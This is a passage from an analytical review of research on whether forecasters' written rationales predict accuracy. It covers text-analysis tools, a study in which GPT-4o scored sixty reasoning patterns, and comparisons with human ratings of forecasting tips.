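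Superforecasters also wrote less elaborately than their reputation might suggest. The manuscript's estimates imply that a superforecaster would write about 82 words and score 2.0 for dialectical complexity, while an untrained person working alone would write about 32 words and score 1.5. Length accounts for around three-fifths of the gap in complexity. A score of 2 on the seven-point scale means that the writer implicitly acknowledges other views. Most superforecasters' rationales were probably much closer to this than to a careful essay weighing both sides.

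### Guessing a writer's group from one rationale

With tens of thousands of rationales, even tiny differences between groups can be detected. To see how useful these differences were for judging a single rationale, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues trained models to predict which of two groups had produced it.

The AUROC was 0.60 for telling trained from untrained people who worked alone, 0.65 for telling trained people in teams from trained people working alone, and 0.64 for telling superforecasters from ordinary trained teams. All three are closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect separation (1.0).

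The researchers tested the models on the same rationales they had used to fit them, which makes the results look better than they would on new text. The inflation is probably small, because each model used only 15 measures and more than 11,000 rationales. But some of the groups contained few people, so a model could have been fitted to their personal habits.

Tentative words contributed almost nothing to any of these comparisons. Comparison classes were most useful for identifying training and teamwork, and much less useful for identifying superforecasters. Dialectical complexity helped identify teams and superforecasters, but it was dropped from the model comparing trained with untrained people who worked alone.

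These tests also involve an easier task than judging whether a forecast is good, since a superforecaster can write a typical superforecaster's rationale and still be wrong.

### What depends on having teammates

In ACE, according to Horowitz and colleagues, team members could read and discuss each other's explanations, while only the researchers saw those of people who worked alone. Teams also received extra instruction in how to explain a forecast and criticise one constructively. So when people in teams wrote differently, they may have been thinking differently, following the instruction, or just talking to each other.

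Some of the differences look purely social. People in teams used more informal words (a category that includes "agree", "haha" and emoticons), wrote "I" more often and posted more links. Sharing a link can make a whole team more accurate, but it is weak evidence of how the person who posted it reasons. In the 2019 tournament, which had no teams, neither quotations nor first-person pronouns were clearly associated with accuracy.

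Horowitz and colleagues looked more closely at how teams in the second and third years of ACE used their discussions. In ordinary teams, the most active member wrote at least eight times as many comments as the average member on about half of the questions. In elite teams, the ratio was usually between three and six. Teams in which more members commented were also more accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for the type of team. The benefit levelled off once about 40% of members commented.

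The researchers analyzed the content of the explanations with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. They set it to find 45 groups, or topics, and scored each explanation by how much of it belonged to each topic. One topic was about teamwork, as when people thanked teammates or said they were following someone's lead. Two others were about analysis, one covering links and sources and the other probabilities and assumptions.

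The researchers then used 8,662 explanations from the elite teams to test whether these topics were associated with more accurate forecasts. Neither kind of analysis was associated with higher accuracy by itself, and language about probability was associated with slightly lower accuracy. Explanations that combined analysis and teamwork were associated with higher accuracy, but only in the elite teams.

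One member of a team, for example, used a simple statistical model to estimate the chance that a price would reach 105, and got about 14%. The forecaster compared this with the 10% implied by option prices, then added, "My calculations are not the most rigorous so pls critique". Counted as a hedge, that sentence suggests doubt about the forecast, but the forecaster was also asking teammates for help that might improve it.

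The statistical evidence for this combination is weak. The effect was significant at the 5% level for the topic about sources, but not for the topic about probability. It is also small at realistic levels. If a tenth of an explanation was about teamwork and a tenth was about sources, both more than was typical, the combination would be associated with a gain of only about 0.03 standard deviations.

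The researchers interpret the combination as a sign of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, but it might equally show that a forecaster had read a teammate's useful research. The study used each person's first explanation but their final forecast, so forecasters had plenty of time in between to learn from others. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about language are observational and can't separate better analysis from new information.

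Dialectical complexity is harder to classify. It rose more with teamwork than with training, which makes sense if teammates supply the opposing arguments. But it also predicted accuracy in 2019, when forecasters didn't work in teams. Those forecasters could still see other views by reading each other's rationales, but they had no teammates to persuade or impress.

The use of comparison classes seems to depend least on the presence of other forecasters. A forecaster can look up how often something has happened without anyone's help, and training raised the comparison-class score as much as teamwork did. A more direct test would calculate the correlations only for ACE forecasters who worked alone and whose explanations no other forecaster could see, but the manuscript reports them only for all conditions combined.

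## The 2026 study that used AI to score sixty reasoning patterns

The comparison-class detector and AutoIC both rely on particular words and phrases, so they can easily count a stray date as a base rate, or a token objection as a serious one. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) described sixty reasoning patterns, called Explanation Quality Markers, and had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, judge how clearly each one appeared in a rationale.

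The AI's scores predicted accuracy better than the older text tools did. Some of the results conflict with earlier findings. Speculative words predicted lower accuracy, and weighing both sides added almost no predictive power.

### From sixty descriptions to one score

The patterns cover biases, analytical methods, use of sources, styles of explanation, attitudes to uncertainty, and how well the explanation fits the forecast. Each has a one- or two-sentence description. "Confirmation Bias", for example, applies when a forecaster favours one outcome and presents evidence for it without looking for evidence for other outcomes. "Timing" applies when a forecaster considers how long the question has left to run.

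The study uses forecasters' first rationales of at least ten words on yes/no questions from ACE. The length filter matters because forecasters could pick stock phrases from a menu. One of these, "Affirming prior forecast," appears more than 37,000 times in the records.

GPT-4o received each rationale along with the question, the possible answers, the rules for resolving it, the date and the forecaster's probability. One question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave this a 2% chance because time was running out and Kim had "not signaled willingness" to talk. GPT-4o scored each rationale on all sixty patterns at once, giving 0 for no evidence of a pattern, 1 for incomplete or mixed evidence, and 2 for clear evidence. Scoring all 55,463 rationales cost about $400.

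Rationales contained an average of 10.7 of the sixty patterns. Reasoning about causes appeared in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. The researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, including the often-recommended method of splitting a problem into parts and estimating each one.

They then combined the other 50 patterns into a single composite score with LASSO. An ordinary regression gives each pattern a weight and chooses the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. With 50 overlapping patterns, some of those weights would reflect chance. LASSO adds a penalty for large weights, so it minimises this total:

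Sum of squared prediction errors + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

If λ is zero, this is an ordinary regression. As λ rises, all the weights shrink, and the least useful ones become exactly zero. A rationale's composite score is the accuracy the resulting model predicts for it.

The researchers split the 368 questions at random into five groups and scored the forecasts in each group with a model fitted to the other four, so no forecast's composite score came from a model fitted to the outcome of the same question.

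The safeguard is weaker for forecaster-level accuracy, where the researchers averaged each person's pattern scores over a season and split the resulting 1,770 records into five groups. Someone who took part in two seasons could be in both the fitting data and the test data, and both sets covered the same questions.

The older text tools went through the same procedure. They supplied 122 measures, including the comparison-class detector, the AutoIC scores and the LIWC categories, plus word count.

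### Better than counting words

| Correlation with accuracy | Sixty-pattern composite | Older text tools |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast level | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Forecaster level | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Assuming normality, as before, if two forecasters are compared, the one with the higher composite score is more accurate about 67% of the time, compared with about 63% for the older tools. The relative improvement is much larger for single forecasts, although the correlation there is still low.

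The gap between the two levels exists partly because luck averages out over many forecasts, but the two accuracy measures also differ. The forecast-level measure uses only a person's first forecast on a question. The forecaster-level measure scores the person's latest probability on every day the question was open, so it rewards people who come back and update. People who write careful first rationales may also be more likely to return, which would raise the forecaster-level correlation even if the rationale contained no more information about the first forecast.

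The results don't depend on one scoring model. With scores from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlations were 0.15 for forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters. The two models' scores for individual patterns agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A more flexible statistical model that allows patterns to interact raised the forecast-level correlation from 0.19 to 0.22.

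The researchers also varied the prompt, for example by shuffling the patterns, and GPT-4o gave the same scores between 82% and 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because about 49 of the sixty scores are zero in an average rationale. A program that always answered 0 would match GPT-4o's original scores about 82% of the time.

The study doesn't independently confirm the ACE results from 2022, because Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues had used the same tournament and had also kept only first rationales of at least ten words. For most patterns, the researchers predicted whether the pattern would go with higher or lower accuracy. Among correlations significant at the 0.1% level, they predicted the direction correctly for 21 of 23 patterns at the forecast level and 34 of 36 at the forecaster level. But Karvetski and Tetlock had worked on both studies, so some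 of these predictions drew on earlier results from the same forecasters, which makes their success less impressive.

### A test on questions from 2025

GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, years after the ACE questions closed. *HindsightBench* (2026) describes how a language model reasoning about a past event can silently draw on information about what happened next. GPT-4o might have rated the argument for 2% as more convincing because its training data showed that the talks had not resumed.

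Karvetski, Huang and colleagues therefore applied the models fitted on ACE, without refitting them, to 42,809 rationales from a team forecasting experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. People had written these rationales before any teamwork began. The experiment's questions resolved in the summer of 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data ends.

The forecasts had a different format. For each unknown quantity, people gave a median and the values they thought it had a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. The scoring rule for such forecasts penalises each value by its distance from the outcome:

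Penalty = α × distance if the value was too low, or (1 − α) × distance if it was too high

Here α is 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Suppose the outcome is 100 and a forecaster gave 80, 95 and 110. The penalties are 0.25 × 20 = 5, 0.50 × 5 = 2.5 and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, for an average of about 3.3. The penalty depends on the question's units, so the researchers converted each penalty into a rank among all the forecasts on that question.

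The composite correlated with accuracy at 0.16 for single forecasts and at 0.46 for the 2,221 forecasters with at least ten usable rationales. These figures are close to the 0.19 and 0.51 from ACE, so hindsight can't explain most of the ACE result. ACE also mixed untrained individuals with elite teams, which can inflate correlations across forecasters. Everyone in the 2025 data was still working alone, so that mix can't be the main explanation either.

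However, there were only 24 questions, so thousands of people were right or wrong about the same few events. The correlations might have been noticeably different if several of those events had turned out differently. In this dataset, the researchers also compared the composite only with human ratings, so the evidence for its advantage over older text tools comes only from ACE.

### The forecast in the prompt

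GPT-4o's input included the forecaster's probability, but the older text tools processed only the explanation. Some of the composite's advantage may therefore come from the probability rather than the explanation.

The forecast can affect how GPT-4o scores several patterns. "Extreme Confidence" is easier to spot in a rationale that comes with a forecast of 0%. GPT-4o needs the forecast to score the patterns for agreement and disagreement between it and the rationale. GPT-4o's own estimate of how likely the event was may also affect its scores. If a forecaster gave the six-party talks a 60% chance, GPT-4o might mark the reasoning as biased or oversimplified because its own estimate was very different. The composite would then partly measure how far the forecast was from GPT-4o's estimate.

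The one-sentence summaries that GPT-4o wrote with its scores would probably not reveal this. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), AI judges, including GPT-4o, shifted their verdicts when a label said that an answer was recent or written by an expert, and their explanations almost never mentioned the labels. That work did not involve forecasting, but a probability in the prompt could have the same kind of effect.

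Neither the 2025 test nor the prompt variations settle the matter, because GPT-4o saw the forecasts in all of them. The researchers could help settle it by rescoring the rationales without the forecasts and by giving the older tools the forecast as an extra measure. Until someone does this, 0.19 and 0.06 are not a fair comparison of two ways of reading text.

This matters less to someone who wants to use the composite, because people who receive a forecast normally see the number as well as the explanation. The composite lets them judge both together.

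### Why weak forecasts are easier to spot

The researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by composite score. The average forecast in the lowest group had a Brier score 0.13 worse than the crowd's. In the third-lowest group, the gap was 0.04. Above that, accuracy improved by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

Among forecasters, standardized accuracy rose from −0.19 in the lowest group to 0.05 in the third. It kept rising, by 0.12 across the middle groups and 0.08 across the top groups. The composite was therefore somewhat useful for comparing good forecasters, but it was little help in judging which of two well-explained forecasts was better.

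The study doesn't test explanations for this pattern. One likely cause is how the Brier score is calculated. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 10% chance, and 10% is about right. A forecaster who says 70% can expect to score worse than the crowd by the square of the difference, 0.6² = 0.36. Nobody can expect to score better than the crowd without knowing something it doesn't. Careless forecasts can therefore score much worse than the crowd, while most good ones score close to it.

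But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in the 2025 data, where accuracy was a rank and a forecast could be as far above the middle as below it. The average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved by 0.07 from the lowest group to the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle groups and 0.01 across the top groups.

The rest may arise because a short explanation reveals some faults but not others. If a forecaster cites no evidence, or writes "almost certain" beside a probability of 55%, a reader can see the fault. A rationale without visible faults could still rest on badly chosen past cases. Two people might both note that an event happened twice in ten years, then one might adjust that 20% rate to 15% and the other to 35%. GPT-4o could reasonably give both rationales high scores, even though at most one of the forecasts is close to the right probability.

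The weights are consistent with this. Agreement between the rationale and the numerical forecast has the largest positive weight, but nearly all rationales show it, so it can only identify the few that don't.

### Compared with a track record

To compare the composite with other signs of skill, the researchers fitted it on one season of ACE and tested it on the next. They did this for three pairs of seasons, with 990 forecaster records in total. The table shows each measure's average correlation with accuracy in the later season.

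| Indicator | Forecast level | Forecaster level |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty-pattern composite | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Smaller updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| More forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text tools | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The rationale predicted the accuracy of a single forecast slightly better than the forecaster's track record did, though none of the indicators predicted it well. The track record was clearly the best predictor of a person's accuracy over a season. The indicators based on updating don't help when people make only one forecast per question.

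For the forecaster-level figures, the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of the season's questions they answered, so anyone who answered few questions scored near zero, the average, regardless of skill. This measure partly reflects activity, which tends to persist from season to season and probably makes the track record a better predictor. The composite also benefits, because the researchers added the number of questions a person answered as a predictor in this analysis. The 0.55 therefore doesn't come from text alone and isn't directly comparable with the 0.51 from the main analysis.

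The table also reports each indicator separately, so it doesn't show how much a rationale would add for someone who already knows the author's record.

The researchers then tried to use the composite to improve crowd forecasts. For each question, they took the first 30 forecasts, kept the 20 or 10 that ranked best on each indicator, and compared their mean or median with that of all 30. Selecting forecasters by their track record, or by their average composite score over the season, gave the clearest improvements. Selecting forecasts by the composite score of each one's rationale helped little, especially for the median.

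Suppose five people give probabilities of 5%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 90%, and the event doesn't happen. Dropping the last forecast lowers the mean from 25% to about 9%, but the median only from 10% to 9%, because one extreme value has little effect on a median. So a score that mainly identifies weak forecasts will add little to a method that already limits their influence.

The gains from choosing people by their season-average composite may also be hard to achieve in practice. Those averages covered the whole season, so the score used for an autumn question could depend partly on rationales the person wrote the following spring.

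### Correlations and regression weights

The study gives a simple correlation and a regression weight for individual patterns. The correlation shows whether forecasts with a pattern were more accurate than forecasts without it. The regression weight shows whether the pattern still helps predict accuracy among forecasts with the same scores on every other pattern.

The two can look very different when patterns overlap. Statistical reasoning, which includes the use of base rates, has a weight of only 0.001 at both levels. But "Inside View", which means judging the current case without looking at past ones, has one of the largest negative weights at the forecaster level. These patterns are nearly opposites. LASSO often keeps one member of such a pair and gives the other little or no weight, so the tiny weight on statistical reasoning doesn't show that base rates are unimportant.

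| Pattern | Weight at forecast level | Weight at forecaster level |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale and number agree | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Rationale and number disagree | −0.005 | −0.031 |
| Outcome is inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Extreme confidence | −0.019 | 0 |
| Speculative terms | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Laments that the situation is too complex | 0 | +0.011 |
| Dialectical reasoning | 0 | 0 |
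| Elaborative reasoning | −0.001 | 0 |
| Statistical reasoning | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Looks only at the current case | 0 | −0.027 |
| Considers the time left | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Oversimplifies | −0.005 | −0.036 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.010 | −0.017 |

Each weight is the predicted change in accuracy when a pattern's score rises by one standard deviation. The first column is in Brier points relative to the crowd and the second in units of standardized accuracy, so the sizes of the weights are comparable only within a column.

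### Speculative words

Tentative words had been associated with accuracy on Good Judgment Open and in the 2019 tournament, but not in ACE. In the 2026 study, the pattern "Speculative Terms" has a negative weight at both levels. Its weight in an ordinary regression at the forecaster level is −0.033, one of the larger weights.

The simple correlation between speculative terms and accuracy probably doesn't obscure a positive relationship. The researchers predicted that these terms would go with lower accuracy. They name every pattern whose correlation went against their prediction at the 0.1% significance level, and speculative terms are not among them.

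The change of sign may come from the description GPT-4o used for scoring, which covers a forecaster who "speculates on what might happen using terms like 'could' or 'might'". "Kim might test a missile to get attention" fits this description well because the forecaster is imagining an event. "A launch seems unlikely" fits less well because it is a cautious conclusion. A LIWC count of tentative words doesn't distinguish between the two sentences. On Good Judgment Open, the phrases associated with the top group were cautious conclusions such as "it seems unlikely".

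Among the older tools, the LIWC category for hedging words had almost no effect in the 2026 data, with a weight of −0.001 for single forecasts and zero for forecasters. This is in line with the 2022 result. People in ACE who used many hedging words were therefore neither clearly better nor clearly worse at forecasting. The negative result appears only when a language model identifies speculation specifically.

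The weight also reflects a comparison between rationales that score the same on the other patterns, including extreme confidence and reliance on gut feeling. It does not show that a forecaster could improve by deleting "might" and changing nothing else.

### Confidence and impossibility

Extreme confidence goes with lower accuracy in the simple correlations at both levels, and it has the largest negative weight for single forecasts. Yet calling an outcome inevitable or impossible has a positive weight, which seems to contradict this.

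The two descriptions overlap heavily. "Extreme Confidence" covers forecasters who say that an event "will" or "will not" happen, or that the outcome is nearly certain, so anyone who calls an outcome impossible will usually score on both patterns. The positive weight therefore means that, among rationales with the same Extreme Confidence score, those that also describe the outcome as inevitable or impossible do better. A forecast that is one standard deviation above average on both patterns still has slightly lower predicted accuracy, because −0.019 + 0.011 = −0.008.

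The difference may arise because some outcomes really are close to impossible, for example when a treaty needs a parliamentary vote and parliament won't sit again before the deadline. A forecaster who explains this has grounds for near-certainty, while someone who just writes "this will not happen" may not. GPT-4o's scores don't separate these cases directly, so this explanation remains a guess.

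The combination also looks different across forecasters. An ordinary regression at that level gives weights of −0.019 for extreme confidence and +0.046 for inevitability or impossibility, for a positive total. The researchers had made no prediction about inevitability or impossibility, because such language could reflect either justified confidence or overstatement.

### Weighing both sides

The pattern "Dialectical Reasoning" corresponds to AutoIC's dialectical complexity. LASSO gave it a weight of zero at both levels, and the ordinary regression for forecasters also gave it a weight of 0.000.

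In the 2022 study, dialectical complexity was one of the best predictors, with a correlation of 0.28 in ACE. This is compatible with the 2026 result because the earlier figure is a simple correlation, and people who weigh both sides may also cite more facts, oversimplify less and pay more attention to deadlines. Once the regression accounts for those habits, adding the use of words like "however" doesn't improve the prediction.

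The measures differ too. GPT-4o could give only three possible scores, and its description of the pattern lists words such as "however" and "although" as cues. The researchers call this pattern a preliminary indicator. A better measure might have kept some predictive weight, but a "however" with no other sign of careful reasoning did little to help predict accuracy.

### Complaints about uncertainty

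The pattern "Wallowing in Uncertainty" applies when a forecaster laments that a situation is too complex to forecast accurately. It had a correlation of 0.12 with forecaster-level accuracy and kept a positive weight, although the researchers had expected it to be associated with poor forecasting, since it looks like giving up.

The pattern has no weight at the forecast level, so a complaint in one rationale isn't a sign that the forecast beside it is better. Complaining may be a habit of people who take the questions seriously, or of people in teams, who were more accurate and had teammates to complain to. The team explanation would also explain why agreeing with a teammate has one of the largest positive weights at the forecaster level, +0.025.

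### When the words match the number

A rationale agrees with its forecast when the outcome it describes as most likely has the highest probability and the doubt in its words matches the size of the number. The 2% forecast on the six-party talks appears to meet both conditions. With a forecast of 45%, the same rationale would probably fail the second.

This is the largest positive weight at both levels. A mismatch could mean that the forecaster was careless, struggled to turn a belief into a probability, or left the real reason for the forecast out of the rationale. In each case, the rationale gives less support to the probability.

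The scores for "Forecast and Rationale Misalign" depended on whether GPT-4o scored the patterns separately or together. In one check, GPT-4o scored 500 rationales one pattern at a time and gave 497 of them a 2 for this pattern, meaning clear evidence that the rationale didn't match the forecast. It didn't give such an excess of 2s when it scored all sixty patterns together. The researchers suggest that seeing related patterns side by side helps the model tell them apart.

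That is plausible, and the scores from the joint prompt do predict accuracy. But the same model gave almost opposite answers to the same question about the same text, depending on what else was in the prompt. A high score for agreement is therefore useful within this procedure, but it is not a reliable finding about any single rationale.

### Longer rationales

The length of a rationale was unrelated to the accuracy of a single forecast, with a correlation between -0.01 and 0.01. Across forecasters, those who wrote longer rationales tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.24. Both figures use the square root of the word count, which limits the influence of a few very long rationales. The plain word count gives 0.19 across forecasters.

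So better forecasters tended to write more, but a long rationale was no sign of a good forecast. The most likely reason is that people who spend time on the tournament write more and also return to update their forecasts, which raises their forecaster-level accuracy. In the ordinary regressions that include all the patterns, the weight on word count is slightly negative at both levels, so longer rationales did not predict better accuracy after controlling for the patterns they contained.

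The final year of ACE offers a rough check on whether writing more makes people more accurate. The organisers told some forecasters they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, not on accuracy. In the manuscript by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, trained people working alone under this rule wrote an average of 62 words and had a standardized accuracy of 0.00, compared with 46 words and 0.01 for those without it. In teams, forecasters under the rule averaged 73 words and scored 0.18, compared with 54 words and 0.21 without it. A regression over all four years gives a more favourable estimate, a gain of 0.04 in accuracy for about 21 extra words. In both analyses, the rule went with much longer rationales and little or no improvement in the forecasts.

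### Teaching people the patterns

All the results so far are correlations, so they can't show that using a pattern makes a forecast better. Training in ACE was assigned at random, which gives some evidence about cause. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared 214 people who received probability training with 199 who received none, all of them new to the tournament that season.

Trained people wrote longer rationales, averaging 42.5 words against 29.0. After adjusting for length and for the number of patterns tested, the researchers found clear increases in five patterns: statistical reasoning, the combination of statistics with causes, recommended forecasting methods, the use of easily found news or data, and reliance on facts. The same five increased without the length adjustment. The first three are close to what the training taught, so GPT-4o's scores respond to real changes in how people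 explain their forecasts.

However, accuracy hardly differed between the groups over the three seasons, averaging −0.12 for trained forecasters and −0.13 for untrained ones. The trained group looked better in the second season, at −0.07 against −0.46, but with so few forecasters the difference could easily be chance. Mellers and colleagues found a benefit from training in the first two years, using many more participants, so this result is weak evidence that training fails. It does show that people can pick up the recommended patterns without a measurable gain in accuracy.

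The composite's weights make this less surprising. Of the five patterns that increased, LASSO dropped four at both levels, and the fifth, statistical reasoning, has a weight of 0.001. The patterns with the most weight, such as agreement between the words and the number or the absence of oversimplification, did not clearly change after training once the researchers adjusted for length.

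## What human readers reward in a forecaster's explanation

Most people who receive a forecast have no scoring model, so they read the explanation and decide whether it convinces them, as people do with an AI model's reasoning trace. In the final season of ACE, in 2014–15, forecasters rated thousands of other people's rationales before anyone knew the outcomes, so their ratings can be used to test how well this works.

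Writers could mark a rationale as useful to others. The organisers then showed it as a "tip" to forecasters on a separate platform who had already made their own forecasts on the same question. They didn't know who had written the tip or what probability came with it. They scored it from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for its use of CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the tournament's training. Each of the ten letters stands for a piece of advice, such as finding comparison classes, hunting for information, knowing the key players or allowing for wildcards.

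### Ratings and accuracy

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues analysed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, about 11 per rationale. They compared the average rating with their sixty-pattern composite, which they had fitted on the three earlier seasons. They made the same comparison in the 2025 team forecasting experiment, where participants also rated rationales.

| Correlation with accuracy | Average human rating | Sixty-pattern composite |
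|---|---|---|
| ACE, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| ACE, forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2025, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 2025, forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In ACE, ratings were almost useless for judging a single forecast. Assuming normality, with a correlation of 0.07, the higher-rated of two rationales comes with the better forecast about 52% of the time. Ratings did help identify the worst forecasts. In the lowest-rated ninth of rationales, the average forecast had a Brier score 0.10 worse than the crowd's, and in the third-lowest ninth it was 0.05 worse. Within the middle and top thirds, higher-rated rationales did not come with clearly better forecasts.

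Ratings were much more informative about people. When averaged over at least ten rated rationales per person, they correlated with accuracy at 0.40. The composite did better, but its lead could be chance, since only 141 forecasters had enough rated rationales. With a minimum of five rationales, the sample grows to 242 people and the lead is clearer, with the composite at 0.48 and ratings at 0.36.

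Raters often disagreed. When two people rated the same rationales, their scores correlated at only 0.33 on average, with a kappa of 0.24. With scores grouped as "above 3" or "3 and below", pairs of raters agreed 69% of the time, compared with about 64% expected by chance.

This disagreement doesn't explain the correlation of 0.07, because averaging removes most of it. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings when any two raters correlate at r:

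Reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 11 raters and a correlation of 0.33 between them, the reliability of the average rating is 3.63/4.30, or about 0.84. Even a perfectly reliable average would correlate with accuracy at only about 0.07/√0.84, or less than 0.08. The disagreement between raters matters more for someone reading alone, because by the same reasoning a single rater's scores would correlate with accuracy at about 0.04.

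### What raters gave credit for

A rationale's average rating had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of its word count. Taking the square root gives each extra word less weight as a text grows, so going from 25 to 100 words matters as much as going from 100 to 225. The same measure of length had a correlation of −0.03 with the accuracy of these forecasts, so a reader who trusted the longer of two rationales would have done no better than chance.

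Raters still recognised many features associated with higher or lower accuracy. They gave higher ratings to rationales that were factual, concrete and attentive to deadlines, and lower ratings to those that relied on gut feeling or oversimplified. Across the patterns and length, the correlations with ratings and the correlations with accuracy were themselves correlated at 0.45.

If readers were trying to judge accuracy, they gave the features the wrong weights. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues fitted two regressions with the same predictors, one for ratings and one for accuracy. Length had the largest weight in the ratings regression but a small negative weight in the accuracy regression. Extreme confidence had a negative weight for accuracy, the largest of any feature, but almost no weight for ratings. The two sets of weights had a correlation of only 0.06.

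However, the raters didn't see each forecaster's probability, as GPT-4o did. A rater who reads "this will not happen" can't tell whether the forecast was 0% or 15%. The raters also couldn't check whether the words matched the number, and that match is the pattern with the largest positive weight in the composite. Part of the gap between 0.07 and 0.23 may therefore come from the missing probability. Nobody has rerun the comparison with the raters and GPT-4o seeing the same information.

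The raters were also answering a different question, because the organisers asked them about usefulness and the checklist, while the researchers fitted the composite to predict accuracy. A long rationale with six relevant facts and a poor conclusion can be very useful to someone who already has their own forecast. Favouring length may therefore have been a sensible way to answer the organisers' questions, even though it was a bad way to find accurate forecasts.

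The choice of rationales may also have made the task harder. Writers had nominated their own, which averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main ACE sample, so many of the careless one-liners that a reader could easily reject were probably missing. But that can't be the main reason for the low correlation, since the composite did well on the same texts.

### Why ratings did better in 2025

In the 2025 data, the average rating predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the composite did (0.19 against 0.16). With 42,809 rationales, the difference is statistically clear, but it is tiny in practice, since either measure would pick the better of two forecasts about 55% or 56% of the time. The ratings' improvement as a predictor since ACE, from 0.07 to 0.19, needs more explanation.

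One difference is that the 2025 participants rated how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts, without a checklist. This may have led them to look for something that should change a forecast rather than check whether the writer had followed good practice.

The forecasts also differed in kind. ACE forecasters estimated the probability that an event would happen, so a well-argued forecast of 20% scored badly whenever the event occurred. The 2025 forecasters estimated quantities, and the researchers ranked the estimates by how close they were to the actual values. If a question asks for next month's inflation rate, someone who looks up the latest figure will usually get closer than someone who guesses, and a reader can see that they looked it up. Factual rationales again got higher ratings in 2025, and facts may be a better guide to accuracy on these questions than on ACE's.

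The 2025 data probably also included more weak rationales, because the researchers didn't limit it to those that writers had nominated. A wider range of quality makes any measure of quality look better. The 2025 raters may also have seen the forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues specify that ACE raters did not see the probability, but in describing the 2025 ratings they don't mention whether participants saw it.

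These differences might have helped the composite too, but it was at a disadvantage because its weights came from ACE's yes/no questions. The result is therefore some evidence that readers can sometimes judge single forecasts, but weaker evidence that they do it better than a scoring model can.

Readers still favoured longer explanations in 2025. The square root of word count correlated with ratings at 0.53, more strongly than any of the sixty patterns did. A model fitted to the ACE ratings also predicted the 2025 ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.54. Raters in both studies seem to have valued much the same qualities in an explanation, but those qualities were more closely associated with accuracy in one setting than in the other.

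At the forecaster level, the composite was clearly ahead in 2025, at 0.46 against 0.33. Perhaps readers were good at noticing a valuable fact in one rationale, while the composite measured habits that a person repeats across questions. Averaging many of one person's rationales would strengthen the evidence of habits more than the evidence of lucky finds.

### Tips that changed readers' forecasts

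If raters were judging usefulness, a fairer test is whether the tips they valued were useful. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017) could check this in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* because raters could update their own forecasts after reading a tip. The study covers 8,498 tips from the same ACE rating exercise, so its findings about ratings and length are not independent of those above.

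Besides each tip's average rating, the researchers measured its influence (how often readers updated their forecasts after seeing it) and its benefit (whether those updates made the forecasts more accurate). They could score benefit only for the 4,317 tips that had prompted an update.

| Correlation with | Rating | Influence | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | – | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Square root of word count | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
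| Prediction from the tip's language | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Readers were more likely to act on tips they rated highly, but acting on those tips was no more likely to improve their forecasts than acting on tips they rated low. Longer tips got higher ratings and prompted more updates, but those updates were no better than the ones prompted by shorter tips.

The correlation of 0.01 makes ratings look less useful than they were. Many benefit scores are based on a single update by one reader, and the resulting random error pushes the correlation towards zero. The organisers also found that about 85% of updates made the reader's forecast more accurate. A highly rated tip could therefore do more good in total if it persuades more people to update, even if each update is no better than average.

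Some of that 85% may have had little to do with what the tips said. A reader who returned to an old forecast could also account for news since then, or for the time that had passed without the event. Even a poor tip might have improved a forecast by prompting someone to look at it again.

Schwartz and colleagues also looked for language associated with each measure after adjusting for length. Tips with more numbers, quotation marks, parentheses and past-tense verbs had higher ratings and more influence, but none of these features was associated with benefit. Beneficial tips contained more adverbs and more subordinating conjunctions, words such as "though", "since" and "whereas" that connect one clause to another.

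Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues link the conjunctions to their finding on dialectical complexity, because complex sentences let a writer relate competing considerations. "Though" and "whereas" fit this reading well, but "since" fits less well because it often introduces a reason for the writer's own conclusion, which would count as elaborative complexity.

The way words were labeled is another reason for caution. The researchers used the Stanford part-of-speech tagger, whose standard English version gives subordinating conjunctions the same label as prepositions such as "in" and "of". Unless they separated the two, the result may partly concern ordinary prepositions. The tagger also labels "not" as an adverb, and "no" and "unlikely" were among the single words most closely associated with benefit.

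Negative words may have helped for a reason unrelated to good argument. Tournament questions often ask whether something dramatic will happen before a deadline, and usually it doesn't. A tip containing the word "unlikely" encourages readers to lower their probabilities, which improves most forecasts on such questions even if the tip gives no good reason. Comparing only tips supporting the same outcome would show whether the conjunctions and adverbs matter by themselves.

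All the language features together predicted benefit only modestly, with a correlation of 0.21, or about 4% of the variation. A "whereas" in one explanation is therefore very weak evidence that acting on that explanation would help. Still, the features that correlated with benefit were different from the ones raters rewarded, and a number or a quotation is much easier to notice than the way a sentence relates two considerations.

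### When the explanation becomes the target

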